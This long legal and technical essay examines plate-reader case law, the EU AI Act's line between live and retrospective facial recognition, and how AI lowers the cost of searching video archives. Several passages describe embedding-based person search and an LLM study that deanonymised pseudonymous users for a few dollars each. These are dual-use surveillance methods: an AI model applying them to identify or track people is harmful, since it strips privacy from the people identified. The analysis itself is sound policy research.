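Judges who ask whether a network captures nearly all of someone's movements must decide how dense a network is too dense. Orin Kerr, the critic of the mosaic theory, explains the difficulty in a lecture that accompanies Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* (2026). If the answer depends on how many cameras a town has, police can stay just below the limit. A local count also misses shared data. Even if Tulsa County owned only one camera, its deputies could look up a car's travels across several states, so the relevant network is the one an officer can search.

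The length of the history matters more to Hill than to Lewis. Her objection to tracking over "an extended period" leaves room for police to search a single afternoon's records without a warrant. Detectives could then still check which cars left the scene of a shooting, which is one of the most useful investigative searches. But courts would again have to decide how long a period requires a warrant, a problem that has troubled them since *Maynard*.

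Alaniz's lack of a good reason makes *Kyle* a sympathetic case, but under Fourth Amendment law, an officer's reason for an act doesn't normally determine whether it is a search. The reason matters later, when a court asks whether police had probable cause and a warrant. If looking up a month of someone's sightings is a search, even a detective with fairly strong suspicions needs a warrant. If it isn't, Alaniz could do it out of curiosity without violating the Fourth Amendment.

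A statute can avoid that choice. Virginia's law requires reasonable suspicion, which a California plate alone would not establish. The law would therefore have forbidden a search like the one in *Kyle*, while letting a detective who had reasonable suspicion proceed without a judge. This is the best evidence for the claim that legislatures are better placed than courts to regulate plate readers. Such a law helps only in states that have passed one, and only if somebody checks the reasons officers type in.

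### Whether *Chatrie* applies to public roads

Flock Safety's *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology* argues that *Chatrie* concerned a different technology and stresses that the ruling never mentions plate readers. Google's service recorded phones continuously, including inside homes and other private places, whereas a roadside camera captures only cars on the road.

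One of the main arguments in *Chatrie* was that officers can't know whether a phone has been inside a home until they examine its records. With plate readers, officers know beforehand that the records won't place a car inside a home, because every record comes from a camera on a street. A judge can therefore accept everything the Supreme Court said about homes and still rule for the police in a plate reader case.

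Other parts of *Chatrie* apply to plates with little change. Like the location records in that case, an archive of plates lets police choose afterwards which hours to examine, though it has large gaps. The Court's refusal to exempt short periods weakens the test in *Schmidt* and *Church*, which asked whether police could see the whole of a person's movements, because the two hours of records in *Chatrie* fell far short of that. After June 2026, police can no longer defend a search of location records merely by arguing that it revealed too little, but they can still argue that everything it revealed was public.

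*Chatrie*'s logic goes too far, though, when fully applied to cars. If the amount of information is irrelevant, looking up one sighting would be a search, and it becomes hard to explain why an officer may read a plate from the sidewalk. Kerr concludes that courts have two coherent options. They can treat use of the cameras as always a search, or as never a search on public roads. He expects judges to divide between the two, even though most people would probably prefer something in the middle. He says courts could adopt something in between, but it would make an "uncomfortable judicial rule".

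*McCarthy* shows that courts can at least state a middle position, but under it police can't tell in advance when their network has become too large to search without a warrant. An officer in Boston could run the same search two years in a row and need a warrant only the second time, because the network had added cameras.

### Competing readings of the recent cases

Matthew Tokson, the legal scholar who has tracked how courts apply *Carpenter*, argues in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026) that recent federal and state cases indicate that warrantless use of the cameras is unconstitutional. He also describes a political backlash, in which more than 80 cities have canceled or declined to renew plate reader contracts, partly because officers had abused the systems.

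The title overstates the change if it is measured by the number of rulings. Davis quotes a 2025 New York decision that found nearly every court had allowed searches of plate databases. Sullum, who sympathizes with the challengers, also says they have almost always lost. He notes that the day after *Kyle*, a California judge dismissed a state constitutional challenge to San Jose's cameras. EFF's *Opposition to demurrer* (2026), a brief the digital rights group published in that case, attacked searches of the archive as detailed, effortless, indiscriminate and retrospective, which closely follows the reasoning of *Carpenter*. The Alabama ruling came two weeks after Tokson's article.

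Tokson's reading is more convincing as a forecast. Most of the decisions against it came before *Chatrie*, and many involved only a few sightings. Several of the judges who ruled for the police said that a larger network might change the answer, and networks are growing. In *Judge rules Flock cameras violate the Fourth Amendment* (Rowe 2026), Hill makes the related point that courts may have to reconsider how older precedents apply as surveillance advances. But Lewis had read both *Kyle* and *Chatrie*, and neither persuaded Lewis that plate readers need a warrant.

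Trial judges can't settle the disagreement because their rulings don't bind one another. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that had already rejected geofence warrants in *Smith*, heard argument on plate readers in October 2026, according to Kerr. If it or the Fourth Circuit adopts Hill's view, police in several states will need warrants for at least some searches of stored plates. Neither *Kyle* nor the Norfolk appeal directly concerns hotlist alerts, so even a clear win for the challengers could leave live identification of cars largely unchanged.

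## Whether the law can tell live use from retrospective use

A law that is stricter on live identification has to settle how much time may pass before a match stops being live. The AI Act uses the phrase "significant delay" but doesn't define it. If courts accept a short delay as significant, police could avoid the ban on live use by waiting briefly. And officers won't know whether they need an exception before they search if nobody can predict how courts will read the phrase.

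### A walker in a square

Under Recital 17, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, police can't avoid the rules on live use "by providing for minor delays", and live use includes searching "near-live" video. The recital doesn't specify how to treat a delay that is more than minor but not obviously significant.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) comes closest to an answer in its section on Article 5(1)(h). The Commission observes that the same devices increasingly do both live and retrospective identification, so only timing separates the two. It says each case should be assessed on its facts, and that, as a general rule, a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the system captured their data.

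Suppose a camera films a woman as she enters a square 30 metres across. Walking at 1.4 metres a second, she leaves it about 21 seconds later. The table assumes she keeps walking in a straight line, in a direction police don't know.

| Match arrives after | Distance from the camera | Area she could be in | Commission's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 14 metres | The square | Live |
| 2 minutes | 170 metres | 9 hectares | Retrospective |
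| 10 minutes | 840 metres | 220 hectares | Retrospective |
| 1 hour | 5 kilometres | 8,000 hectares | Retrospective |

A two-minute delay makes the match only slightly less useful to police. An officer who knows which way she went and runs after her from the camera at 4 metres a second will catch her in about 65 seconds. A colleague in the next street may not need to run. The match is retrospective under the test, yet police can still stop her, and they have hardly any more time to check it than they would have had in the square. After ten minutes the search area is 25 times larger than at two minutes, and after an hour police would need a new sighting. The match loses its usefulness gradually, with no sharp drop when she leaves the square.

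Under the test, the same delay can also be significant in one setting and not in another. A match that takes two minutes is probably live at a concert, where the audience stays for hours. The Commission's examples are easier to classify. Screening visitors as they enter a concert is live use, and searching the footage afterwards for someone who caused an incident is retrospective use. The classification depends heavily on what counts as "the place". A marcher in a demonstration passes a street corner in seconds but may stay in the march all afternoon. If the place is the corner, almost any delay is significant, but if it is the demonstration, an hour's delay may not be.

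Lawyers and campaigners have read the Commission's sentence differently. *EU AI Act unpacked #28*, by the law firm Freshfields, concludes that a search falls outside the ban if the person has probably left before the system processes the image, although the system remains high-risk. *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights* (Simon, Iwańska, Jakubowska and colleagues, 2025) treats a search as live unless the person has probably left. Freshfields' reading fits the Commission's words "at least" better, because they mean that a delay is significant if the person has probably left, but that a shorter delay could also be significant.

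Neither reading treats the match at two minutes as live use, but the wording against evasion might. If police set their software to hold each alert until the person had left the square, the use would be retrospective under the Commission's sentence but live under Recital 17. The recital should prevail because legislators adopted it as part of the Act, and Article 3 itself includes "limited short delays" in live use. The guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission also describes live systems as tools for reacting quickly and tracking people's movements, which fits a two-minute alert that an officer responds to at once.

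A court that looked at the purpose of the delay would therefore probably treat the two-minute match as live. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise understands the inquiry as factual and meant to stop police from adding an artificial delay. The wording helps less when nobody planned the delay, for example when an officer took four minutes to find a clear frame and upload it.

### Hungary's facial recognition law and Budapest Pride

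In March 2025, Hungary's parliament banned the Budapest Pride march and allowed police to use facial recognition to find people who attended anyway. Attendees faced fines of 200,000 forints, about €500. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, called the plan illegal, according to Zsiros (2025) in *Hungary's Gay Pride surveillance would breach the EU's AI Act*. But a European Commission spokesperson said its legality under the Act would depend on whether police identified people live or afterwards.

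The spokesperson's answer is closer to the text. No exception to the live ban covers attendance at a forbidden march. If the use was retrospective, the Act's specific rules for it did not yet apply, and they still don't. Data protection law and fundamental rights law would limit the use either way, but under the AI Act, the length of the delay determined whether it was banned or almost unrestricted.

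The system compares still images, not a continuous video feed. According to Simon and colleagues, who reconstructed the process from the legislation, police take a frame from their video of an assembly and send it to a state forensic institute's database, which draws on identity cards, passports and driving licences. The software returns codes for the five closest matches, and police decide whether one of them is the suspect. Because the new law lets police connect to the database directly, and they can open proceedings on the spot, Simon and colleagues conclude that police could identify a protester within moments. The researchers had asked the police to confirm how the connection works but doubted they would get a satisfactory reply.

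If their account is right, it shouldn't matter that police use stills. An officer who uploads a frame while the march is passing gets the same result as a live camera, only more slowly and for fewer people. Liberties (2025), a civil liberties group that worked on the analysis, reports that the Hungarian government defended the system as merely "near-instant". That defence fails because the Act covers identification that happens "near-instantaneously". The government would have a stronger defence if police uploaded their frames the next day, but the legislation alone doesn't show whether they do.

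*Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act*, by the Hungarian civil liberties group HCLU, proposes a different test, under which identification is live if it happens fast enough to affect how people behave during the event. This fits the Act's stated aim of not deterring people from gathering, and it avoids arguments about location. But the test isn't in the Act, and it is hard to apply because people may also stay home if they expect a fine in the post a month later.

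### Uses that combine live and retrospective identification

In *Kyle*, the Oklahoma plate reader case, a deputy searched stored records during a roadside stop. The AI Act doesn't cover plates, but police could do the same with faces by photographing a driver and looking for her in last month's footage. The photograph is seconds old, which suggests live use, but the footage was recorded long before the search, which suggests retrospective use. The European Commission discusses a similar case, in which police covertly photograph someone with a phone and immediately run the picture against a database. It says only that the ban may apply, depending on the circumstances.

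Cases like this are awkward because the Act classifies uses by the time between capture and match, while the argument for stricter live rules is mostly about the time between a match and what police do next. At the roadside, an officer may make a hurried decision about a driver within minutes of a match, based on a long history of records that are weeks old.

Police could also have software search the previous five minutes of video every five minutes. Each search on its own looks retrospective, because someone filmed at the start of the period could be 420 metres away by the time the search runs. Together, though, the searches cover everybody who passes, on average two and a half minutes after they are filmed.

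The New Jersey Supreme Court dealt with almost the same arrangement for messages in *Facebook, Inc. v. State* (2023). Investigators in two drug cases wanted the contents of two users' accounts every 15 minutes for the next 30 days, or 2,880 deliveries per account. Facebook could not supply them any faster. The state argued that the messages would already be in storage by the time Facebook delivered them, so it needed only an ordinary warrant, not a wiretap order.

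The New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, calling the arrangement the functional equivalent of a wiretap. It pointed out that on the state's reasoning, police could avoid the wiretap law by asking Facebook to wait a few minutes. Federal courts had required an interception to happen during transmission, as in *Steve Jackson Games*, but the court noted that those cases concerned old messages, while the police here wanted messages that nobody had written yet.

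That distinction would work well for cameras. A court could ask whether police had permission to search footage recorded after the permission was granted. If so, the surveillance is effectively live, whether results arrive after five seconds or fifteen minutes. The ruling interprets New Jersey's wiretap law and constitution and concerns private messages, so it isn't binding for video surveillance. Its reasoning also wouldn't cover a single search of the last five minutes of footage.

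A retrospective match can also put somebody on a live watchlist. Moscow police did much the same in *Glukhin*, the metro protest case. *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* (Tracol, 2025) cites the case as an example of both kinds of identification. This combination poses the least difficulty for the Act's definition, because each step is easy to classify. Under the Act, the live search would have been illegal for such a minor offence. But the ban on live use doesn't cover the retrospective search that made the live one possible.

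### Attempts to close the gap

Washington State chose broader wording in a 2020 law on facial recognition, the Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 43.386 RCW Facial Recognition*. State and local agencies need a warrant for three things, except in emergencies or under a court order to find a missing person or identify someone who has died:

- "real-time or near real-time identification"
- "ongoing surveillance", which means tracking a particular person through public places over time, either live or in historical records
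- "persistent tracking", which means following someone without identifying them, once the agency has kept the face template for more than 48 hours or linked it to data that could identify the person

The law doesn't define "near real-time", so the term moves the boundary between live and retrospective use but leaves it unclear. A match two minutes after the woman left the square would almost certainly count as near real-time, while one after an hour might not. But the distinction matters less than in Europe, because police need a warrant to go on to track her from camera to camera, even if all the footage is a month old. A long enough delay can remove the warrant requirement only when police identify someone once and don't try to track them afterwards.

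The 48-hour rule is weaker because an agency could follow an unnamed person for two days, delete the template and arguably start again with a new picture, although a court might treat that as ongoing surveillance. The law also covers only technology that analyses faces, so it doesn't apply to software that tracks a person by their red coat. The AI Act may cover some anonymous tracking. The European Commission argues that following a fleeing suspect can count as identification, because the Act's exceptions refer to locating suspects. Privacy International's *Washington State University's police department uses facial recognition technology* describes a campus police policy that adopts the state's categories, so at least one department has found them usable in its own rules, though this doesn't show how its officers understand "near real-time".

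ARTICLE 19's *Human rights must be at the heart of the upcoming Commission guidelines* sets out a request that European campaigners made in January 2025, just before the Commission issued its guidelines. They asked it to treat a delay as significant only from 24 hours after capture. More than 20 groups signed, including Amnesty International and EDRi, according to Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge priority to human rights in AI Act implementation*. The Commission didn't adopt the proposal.

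A 24-hour rule would be easy to apply, since an officer or auditor could compare two timestamps. It would settle the cases of the walker in the square, the marcher and the five-minute searches. It would also ban much ordinary detective work. If a shop camera filmed a thief at noon, police could not run facial recognition on the footage until noon the next day, because simple theft is not among the offences that justify live use. The search after the concert, which the Commission calls retrospective, would count as live. The groups would have had little objection to this, since they wanted to ban retrospective identification as well.

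Liberties later proposed stricter limits, which would allow retrospective searches only on still images of people suspected of serious crimes and apply the full ban to any system "capable of operating in real-time or near real-time". The ban would then depend on what a system can do rather than on whether it is used live. If the same equipment increasingly handles both live and retrospective searches, the ban would cover much of the equipment police now use to search old footage.

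Saxony, in eastern Germany, has taken the opposite approach. Under the Sächsischer Landtag's *Gesetz zur Änderung polizeirechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), live identification generally requires a judge's order and either a grave threat or a search for a missing person or a victim of certain crimes. Any police officer may order "retrospective" identification from data the police already hold if this is essential to avert a danger to public safety. The officer may use it to establish who someone is or where they are now.

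Neither provision sets a minimum delay. Footage from a minute ago may already be in a police system, and a match in it would show roughly where somebody is. The AI Act's definition still applies in Saxony, so such a search could be illegal live use, but the officer has to judge that without a set figure. The legislators foresaw part of the problem and barred police from using their separate internet search power on live streams.

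### Unclear edges and ordinary cases

Defenders of the distinction can reply that most legal lines have unclear edges but still settle ordinary cases. For example, using a van to scan shoppers against a watchlist is live use, while a detective's search of last month's footage is retrospective.

The legal definition of live use was clear enough that police at Prague's airport switched off a working facial recognition system and went to court. They had used the system since 2019 and suspended it in 2025 because Czech law, following the AI Act, now required a judge's approval, according to Radio Prague International's *Prague Airport halts facial recognition over EU AI rules*. They applied in December, and the High Court in Prague approved the system. danovky.cz's *Face recognition at airports gets green light from High Court* calls the ruling the first practical application of Article 5. The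 court considered whether the cameras were necessary and proportionate, and did not need to measure a delay. By February 2026 the system had been off for about six months and police were preparing to restart it, according to Expats.cz's *AI facial recognition cleared to return to Prague airport under strict limits* (2026).

A delay of a few seconds need not make it hard to tell live use from retrospective use. Krempl's *Saxony and Berlin* describes a secret camera system called PerIS that photographed drivers and passengers and compared them with suspects "with a time delay of a few seconds". According to heise online's *PerIS*, an official at Saxony's data protection authority wrote that live comparison of passers-by's faces was undoubtedly unconstitutional. The authority had earlier raised no serious objection when Dresden police searched footage of a football riot retrospectively. It could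 distinguish the two uses, but police had not informed it about PerIS.

The reply is right about most police work today but less convincing about borderline cases, because police can choose to work close to the line between live and retrospective use. A force can upload frames during a march instead of the next morning, and faster processing makes that easier. Which side of the line a search falls on also matters a great deal under the AI Act. Hungary's law concerned a whole demonstration, and the Commission could not say whether the Act banned the plan without knowing how quickly police would process the pictures.

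## How AI changes the cost of searching an archive

A city learns very little from its cameras if nobody has time to watch the footage, and critics of video archives argue that this used to protect people. Police could in theory trace almost anyone through old recordings, but the work took so many hours that they kept it for serious crimes. If AI has removed most of that work, a law that restricts live identification but leaves retrospective searches fairly free now permits much more than it used to, even if its wording hasn't changed.

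### What it cost to follow a car

Justice Alito made a similar argument about tracking in *Jones* but gave no figures. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) supplied them by estimating what federal agents would spend to track one car secretly and continuously for 28 days, at $50 per hour for each agent.

| Method | Cost per hour | Cost for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
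| Five agents in five cars | $275 | $184,800 |
| Two agents following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker on the car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone tracking through the cheapest phone company | $0.04 | $30 |

The GPS tracker is cheap because agents spend only four hours attaching and removing it, while a team in cars has to work for all 672 hours. Bankston and Soltani proposed that a technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it is at least ten times cheaper than the one it replaces. Their rule fits the Supreme Court's decisions. The Court allowed the beeper in *Knotts*, which cut the cost by a little over half, while the GPS tracker in *Jones* was hundreds of times cheaper than a beeper.

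They admit that ten is a somewhat arbitrary number. Their rule also faces an objection from *Knotts*, where the Court refused to treat efficient policing as unconstitutional. They reply that efficiency is welcome and that only radical increases in police power need new legal limits.

Bankston and Soltani's estimates of what police spend to get location data omit the cost of reviewing it, which is the most important cost for archives. Reviewing a GPS trace takes little time, but reviewing video was most of the work, because the footage already existed and somebody still had to watch it.

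The difficulty of searching an archive never protected phone and plate records much, because they consist of text and numbers that an ordinary database can search. The Supreme Court had already remarked in *Carpenter* that police could get phone records at the click of a button. Recent AI has therefore made the biggest difference to searches of video and of the pictures that plate readers take.

### How software searches video

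Modern video search does the expensive work once, in advance, and then answers each question cheaply. It usually works like this:

1. Software finds the people and vehicles in each frame.
2. A model turns each of them into an embedding, the list of numbers that face recognition also uses.
3. An index groups similar embeddings together.
4. A detective enters a photograph or a written description, and a model turns that into an embedding too.
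5. The index returns the stored images whose embeddings are closest.

Cosine similarity, a common measure of closeness, is calculated by multiplying two lists number by number, adding up the results and dividing by the product of their vector lengths. If the query is (3, 4), an image at (4, 3) scores 24/25, or 0.96, while one at (4, −3) scores zero. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. The index saves time by comparing the query only with the most promising groups, so a search of billions of images can take a fraction of a second.

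Written descriptions work as search queries because developers train the model on captioned pictures until each caption's embedding lies close to its picture's. The detective can then search for "man with a red backpack" even if nobody labeled the footage with those words.

Training also determines what a model treats as similar. *MINER* (Nir, Strugo and Shamir, 2026) describes a model trained to recognize people after they change clothes. During training, the model had to place pictures of one person in very different outfits close together, and pictures of different people who looked alike far apart. It gradually learned to rely on features such as body shape. The same approach works for gait, damage to a car or what someone is doing, so police can look for a person whose face and license plate the camera never captured.

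Vu, Tran Thi and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Vision-Language Ensemble with Disagreement-Aware Reranking for Text-Based Person Anomaly Retrieval*, tested search by behavior, where a system must distinguish someone walking down stairs from someone falling down them. Their system combined several embedding models. When its configurations disagreed about the best match, as they did in 15 percent of searches, a slower model that processes text and images together compared the top ten candidates.

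### A thousand cameras for a month

Suppose a city keeps 30 days of video from 1,000 cameras. That is 720,000 hours, or about 2.6 billion frames at one frame a second. At Bankston and Soltani's rate of $50 an hour, watching all of it once at normal speed would cost $36 million and occupy about 277 agents for a full year.

Published prices for machine processing vary widely. Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API pricing* lists $0.10 a minute for software that labels objects in stored video, which comes to $4.3 million for the whole archive. A general-purpose AI model can also process the frames, and AI companies charge for this by the token, a small unit of text or image. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI*, a 2025 price list, counts 258 tokens for each second of video at one frame a second. Google Cloud charges $0.75 per million input tokens for its Gemini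 3.7 Flash model until the end of 2026. If this newer model uses the same number of tokens, processing the archive once costs about $500,000, plus a charge for the model's output.

Computing embeddings costs even less. Nir and colleagues processed 329 images a second on one A100, a chip made for AI. At that speed, 2.6 billion images take about 2,190 hours, which costs about $4,400 if the chip rents for $2 an hour. Each of their images showed one person, so a city whose frames contain five people on average would pay about $22,000, plus the cost of finding those people in the frames.

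| Method | First pass through the archive | Each further question |
|---|---|---|
| People watching at normal speed | $36 million | Up to $36 million |
| Labeling service | $4.3 million | Almost nothing, if the labels cover it |
| AI model reading every frame | $500,000 | $500,000, if it has to read them again |
| Embeddings, five people per frame | About $22,000 | Almost nothing |

These figures exclude cameras, engineers and software licenses, and a police force would probably buy a finished product at a higher price. The force would also need a provider whose terms of use allow the work. But even if the embeddings really cost ten times as much, they would cost less than 1 percent as much as human viewing.

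The last column matters more than the first. A viewer who has spent a month looking for a man in a green coat has to start again if the detective then asks about a white van, unless someone took detailed notes. With embeddings, the second search takes a few seconds of computing. If police search the archive 1,000 times, the indexing costs $22 per search.

Prices had fallen a long way before the latest models appeared. In 2021 AWS, Amazon's cloud business, cut its price for some image analysis functions to $0.00025 per image for its largest customers. At that rate, analyzing the archive would have cost about $650,000. The newer change is in what police can ask. Older services mostly compared faces or applied a fixed set of labels.

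The example also shows that the tenfold rule's result can depend on which service a police force buys, which would be hard to defend in a constitutional rule. Google's labeling service is about eight times cheaper than human viewing, so it would fall just below the tenfold threshold, while an AI model that reads the same footage is about 70 times cheaper and would exceed it.

Comparing software with human viewing is also unfair in many cases. A detective who knows that a burglary took place between 2 and 4 p.m. near five cameras has ten hours of video to watch, at a cost of $500. Software saves that detective a day's work, which is useful but doesn't greatly expand police power. It makes a much bigger difference when police don't know the time or place. Without software, somebody might have had to watch most of the archive to find out whether a suspect met a certain woman during the month,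 so in practice nobody tried.

Cost used to prevent most open-ended searches of that kind in video, and a duration limit matters more where cost no longer prevents them.

### How well the searches work

In most of these tests, researchers give the system a photograph or description and check how often it ranks the right person or image first. The results depend heavily on the test conditions.

Vu and colleagues tested a system that searched 36,773 images using 1,978 written descriptions. It ranked the right image first for 85.1 percent of the descriptions and in the top ten for 98.7 percent. Without the 34,795 images that the organizers had added as distractions, it ranked the right image first for 90.3 percent. The thousand-camera archive is about 70,000 times larger than this test set, so accuracy would probably drop further unless police first narrowed the search by time or place.

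Nir and colleagues tested whether their model could match people across cameras. On two datasets, it ranked the right person first 100 and 93.8 percent of the time in conventional tests, which don't require a change of clothes. When people had changed clothes, the best scores on the same datasets were 74.5 and 60.9 percent. In a competition using overhead cameras, which don't show faces, the method ranked the right person first 99.8 percent of the time with color images and 97.2 percent with sensors that record only depth. Hiding people's faces therefore doesn't make footage anonymous, at least over short periods and at close range.

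Gait recognition has the widest gap in accuracy between good and bad conditions. *Identity World Model* (2026) lists a 2025 method whose top match was correct 88.6 percent of the time on average, on a dataset of 200 people in varied clothing. For *GaitFace* (2026), Komaty, Luevano and colleagues filmed 70 volunteers outdoors at distances of up to 100 meters, in two sessions several weeks apart. Every gait model they tested averaged below 29 percent. One model, which they had chosen for its good results at short range and which was trained on the same 200-person dataset, averaged less than 11 percent. Random guessing would score 1.4 percent.

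| Task | Easier conditions | Right first | Harder conditions | Right first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding behavior from a description | No added distractions | 90.3% | 34,795 more images | 85.1% |
| Matching people across cameras | No change of clothes required | 93.8–100% | Changed clothes | 60.9–74.5% |
| Recognizing gait | 200-person dataset | 88.6% | Up to 100 meters away | Under 29% |

Even the harder tests are easier than police work in some ways. Nir and colleagues trained a separate model for each dataset, while a city would need one that works on cameras it was not trained on. *CMCC-ReID* (2026) notes that methods with good scores on controlled benchmarks struggle in long-term surveillance, where people change clothes and cameras switch between color and infrared. Vu and colleagues' collection also contained a correct match for every description. In a real archive the person may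 be absent, and a system that simply returns the nearest images will then return images of other people.

### From a record to a name

Police who find someone in an archive may still need to work out who that person is. The best recent evidence on this second step comes from written text. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts.

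They first collected 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts. An AI agent with web search then tried to name each user. It named 226 (67 percent) correctly and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. At Bankston and Soltani's rate, $4 pays for less than five minutes of a human agent's time.

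In a larger test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000. In a process similar to video search, a model summarized each person, turned the summary into an embedding and found the 100 closest accounts. A second model picked the most likely match, and a third checked the choice and gave a confidence score. When the researchers accepted matches strictly enough for 99 percent of them to be correct, the full process found 45.1 percent of the right accounts. Embeddings alone found 4.4 percent, and an older method that compared lists of attributes found 0.1 percent.

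The reasoning step helped far more here than in Vu and colleagues' image search, where the slower model raised the share of correct first answers only from 85.08 to 85.13 percent. One likely explanation is that years of posts contain many more small facts for a model to check against one another than a single picture does.

Larger collections made the task harder, but only gradually. When 90 percent of accepted matches were correct, the process found 68 percent of the accounts with 1,000 candidates and 55 percent with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to about 27 percent for 100 million candidates, though they tested nothing near that size.

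The researchers acknowledge that people who link their accounts to LinkedIn are probably easier to identify than people trying to hide. They also ran the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who discussed their past research, it apparently identified nine correctly and two wrongly. Nobody can fully verify those matches, but this test is closer to a real attempt to identify someone.

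These experiments weaken the assumption that records without names are safe because linking them to people takes too much effort. Lermen and colleagues argue that a skilled investigator could have used the same clues, and that AI mainly makes it cheaper to do so. None of the experiments used camera footage or location records, so they don't show that AI can name a stranger on video. But a city could combine both kinds of search. For example, it could find someone's repeated visits to an office on video and have a model compare them with public staff pages and event listings.

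### Search by description in police products

American police already have tools that search images by written description. Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* describes a feature that lets officers type "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" or "dark SUV with rear bumper damage" and get matching images. The feature searches video and plate readers, including cameras that other agencies have agreed to share. In August 2025, Flock announced another tool that lets investigators search records and images in ordinary language. It returns a few dozen relevant images in a few seconds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025).

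Police use the feature to look for people as well as cars. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports at least hundreds of such searches by departments around the country, including "heavy-set male with a black and white hat" and "person on skateboard". Some covered many hundreds of cameras at once, and some mentioned the person's race or signs of their political views. Unlike a plate search, which starts with one vehicle, a search for a political slogan on a shirt returns everyone who wore it, much as a geofence returns everyone who was in an area.

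Flock is also expanding what officers can search. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, writes that police will be able to get live feeds and 15-second clips from plate readers that used to supply only still pictures. It expects natural-language searches to cover passengers and bystanders too. Stanley (2025), also writing for the ACLU, reports that Flock has apparently begun to analyze driving patterns for suspicious behavior. That would be a bigger change than faster search, because the software would flag people to investigate before a detective had searched for anything.

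Police can use FreeForm to search video by description, but no independent test of its accuracy appears to be public. Flock's examples show what officers can type, and 404 Media's data show what they have typed, but neither shows how often the results include the right person or how many wrong people appear with them. The academic benchmarks are a poor substitute because they use different models and cameras, and searches whose correct answers are already known.

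### The costs that remain

Poor footage is the hardest obstacle to overcome. In Komaty and colleagues' recordings, a face 100 meters away measured about 18 by 22 pixels without optical zoom, and the four face recognition models they tested did little better than guessing on footage from a third-floor camera. With zoom, faces at the same distance measured about 210 by 250 pixels, and the best model missed only 0.5 percent of true matches when given three reference pictures. An operator watching live can zoom in, but a detective searching last month's video can't recover detail the camera never recorded.

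With stored video, combining many frames of the same person partly solves this problem. In footage shot from the ground floor without zoom, the best models recognized about 80 percent of people after combining 40 frames and using ten reference pictures.

Low resolution does less damage to searches by description. In *Cross-Resolution Semantic Transfer for Robust Text-to-Image Retrieval in Low-Resolution Surveillance*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) shrank pictures of people from 384 by 128 pixels to 32 by 16. A standard model's first result was correct 73 percent of the time before the reduction and 56 percent after it. Special training raised the lower figure to 62 percent. Even without that training, the right person was in the top ten results 86 percent of the time. This is too inaccurate to identify someone automatically but good enough for a detective who will look through ten pictures.

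With AI, staff time becomes the main cost of each search. Researchers often report top-five and top-ten scores for this reason, and *ICON* (2026) explains that these scores simulate an operator who checks a short list. If a detective spends ten seconds on each of 50 images, a search takes about eight minutes and costs $7. A vague description takes longer. If one frame in a million resembles it by chance, the thousand-camera archive produces about 2,600 false matches, which take about seven hours to check. These matches can also harm people if nobody checks them properly.

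Storage costs money too. At an assumed two megabits a second per camera, a month of video from 1,000 cameras fills about 650 terabytes. Sharper pictures need more space, so a city that wants to recognize distant faces has to pay for better lenses and larger archives. Embeddings need far less space, about 2.7 terabytes at 512 numbers per frame and two bytes per number. A police force could therefore delete the video and keep the embeddings for years, though it would then have no picture with which to check a match. A retention limit that mentions only footage might not cover the embeddings.

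Incompatible systems still slow investigators down, but companies sell products to fix that. In an announcement republished by Stirm Group, Flock said investigators often have to work across several disconnected databases. Its product Flock Nova combines data from Flock's cameras with emergency dispatch records, police files and public sources. Private cameras outside such a system remain harder to search because someone must first obtain and convert the video.

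### Which use gains more

AI makes live monitoring cheaper as well. At the speed Nir and colleagues measured, four chips could process one image a second from each of 1,000 cameras as it arrives. Google charges $0.002 a minute for video input to one of its live models, or about $86,000 for 720,000 hours. Reading stored video costs more, at $500,000, mainly because the live model processes far less detail, about 33 tokens a second instead of 258. FreeForm can also send alerts when something matches a description. Watching 1,000 screens used to require as many people as reviewing 1,000 recordings, so the cost of the watching itself has fallen by a broadly similar factor for both.

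Live and retrospective identification differ in cost after the software finds a match. Police usually need an officer close enough to act on a live alert, and AI doesn't reduce that officer's wages or travel time. Reviewing a retrospective match takes a few minutes at a desk. A live system can also find a person only when they pass a camera, whereas a new search of an archive covers the whole past month at once.

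Searching by description works better on archived footage than on live feeds. A live alert for a man in a blue shirt would go off all day in a busy city. In an archive, a detective can limit the same search to one street and one hour, look at the results and then refine the wording. Live systems are most useful when police have a face or a license plate to look for, and software could already compare those with a watchlist before the latest AI models.

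AI therefore helps retrospective identification more than live identification, mainly because police can now search old video without knowing the time or place. It helps little when a detective already knows both, or when the footage is too poor to show much. But in cities with good cameras and connected systems, searching old footage no longer takes most of the labor that once protected the people in it. The AI Act's strictest rules apply to live identification, where AI has changed the total cost less.

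## Harms recorded from live use and from retrospective use

The recorded errors mostly suggest that retrospective identification does more harm than live identification. At least eleven wrongful arrests in the United States began with a search of a stored image, and some of the people arrested spent months in jail. In London, live cameras scanned more than three million faces in a year, and police reported ten false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. Supporters of stricter rules on live identification still expect it to do more harm, mainly because officers must act on a match before the person walks away. These figures can't show which use is more dangerous, because American police seldom scan crowds live and British police keep poor records of their retrospective searches.

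### How many false matches to expect

If a system reports every pair of faces that scores above a fixed threshold, the expected number of false matches is the number of comparisons multiplied by the false match rate. The number of comparisons is the number of faces police check multiplied by the number of faces they check each one against. The table uses a rate of one in a million.

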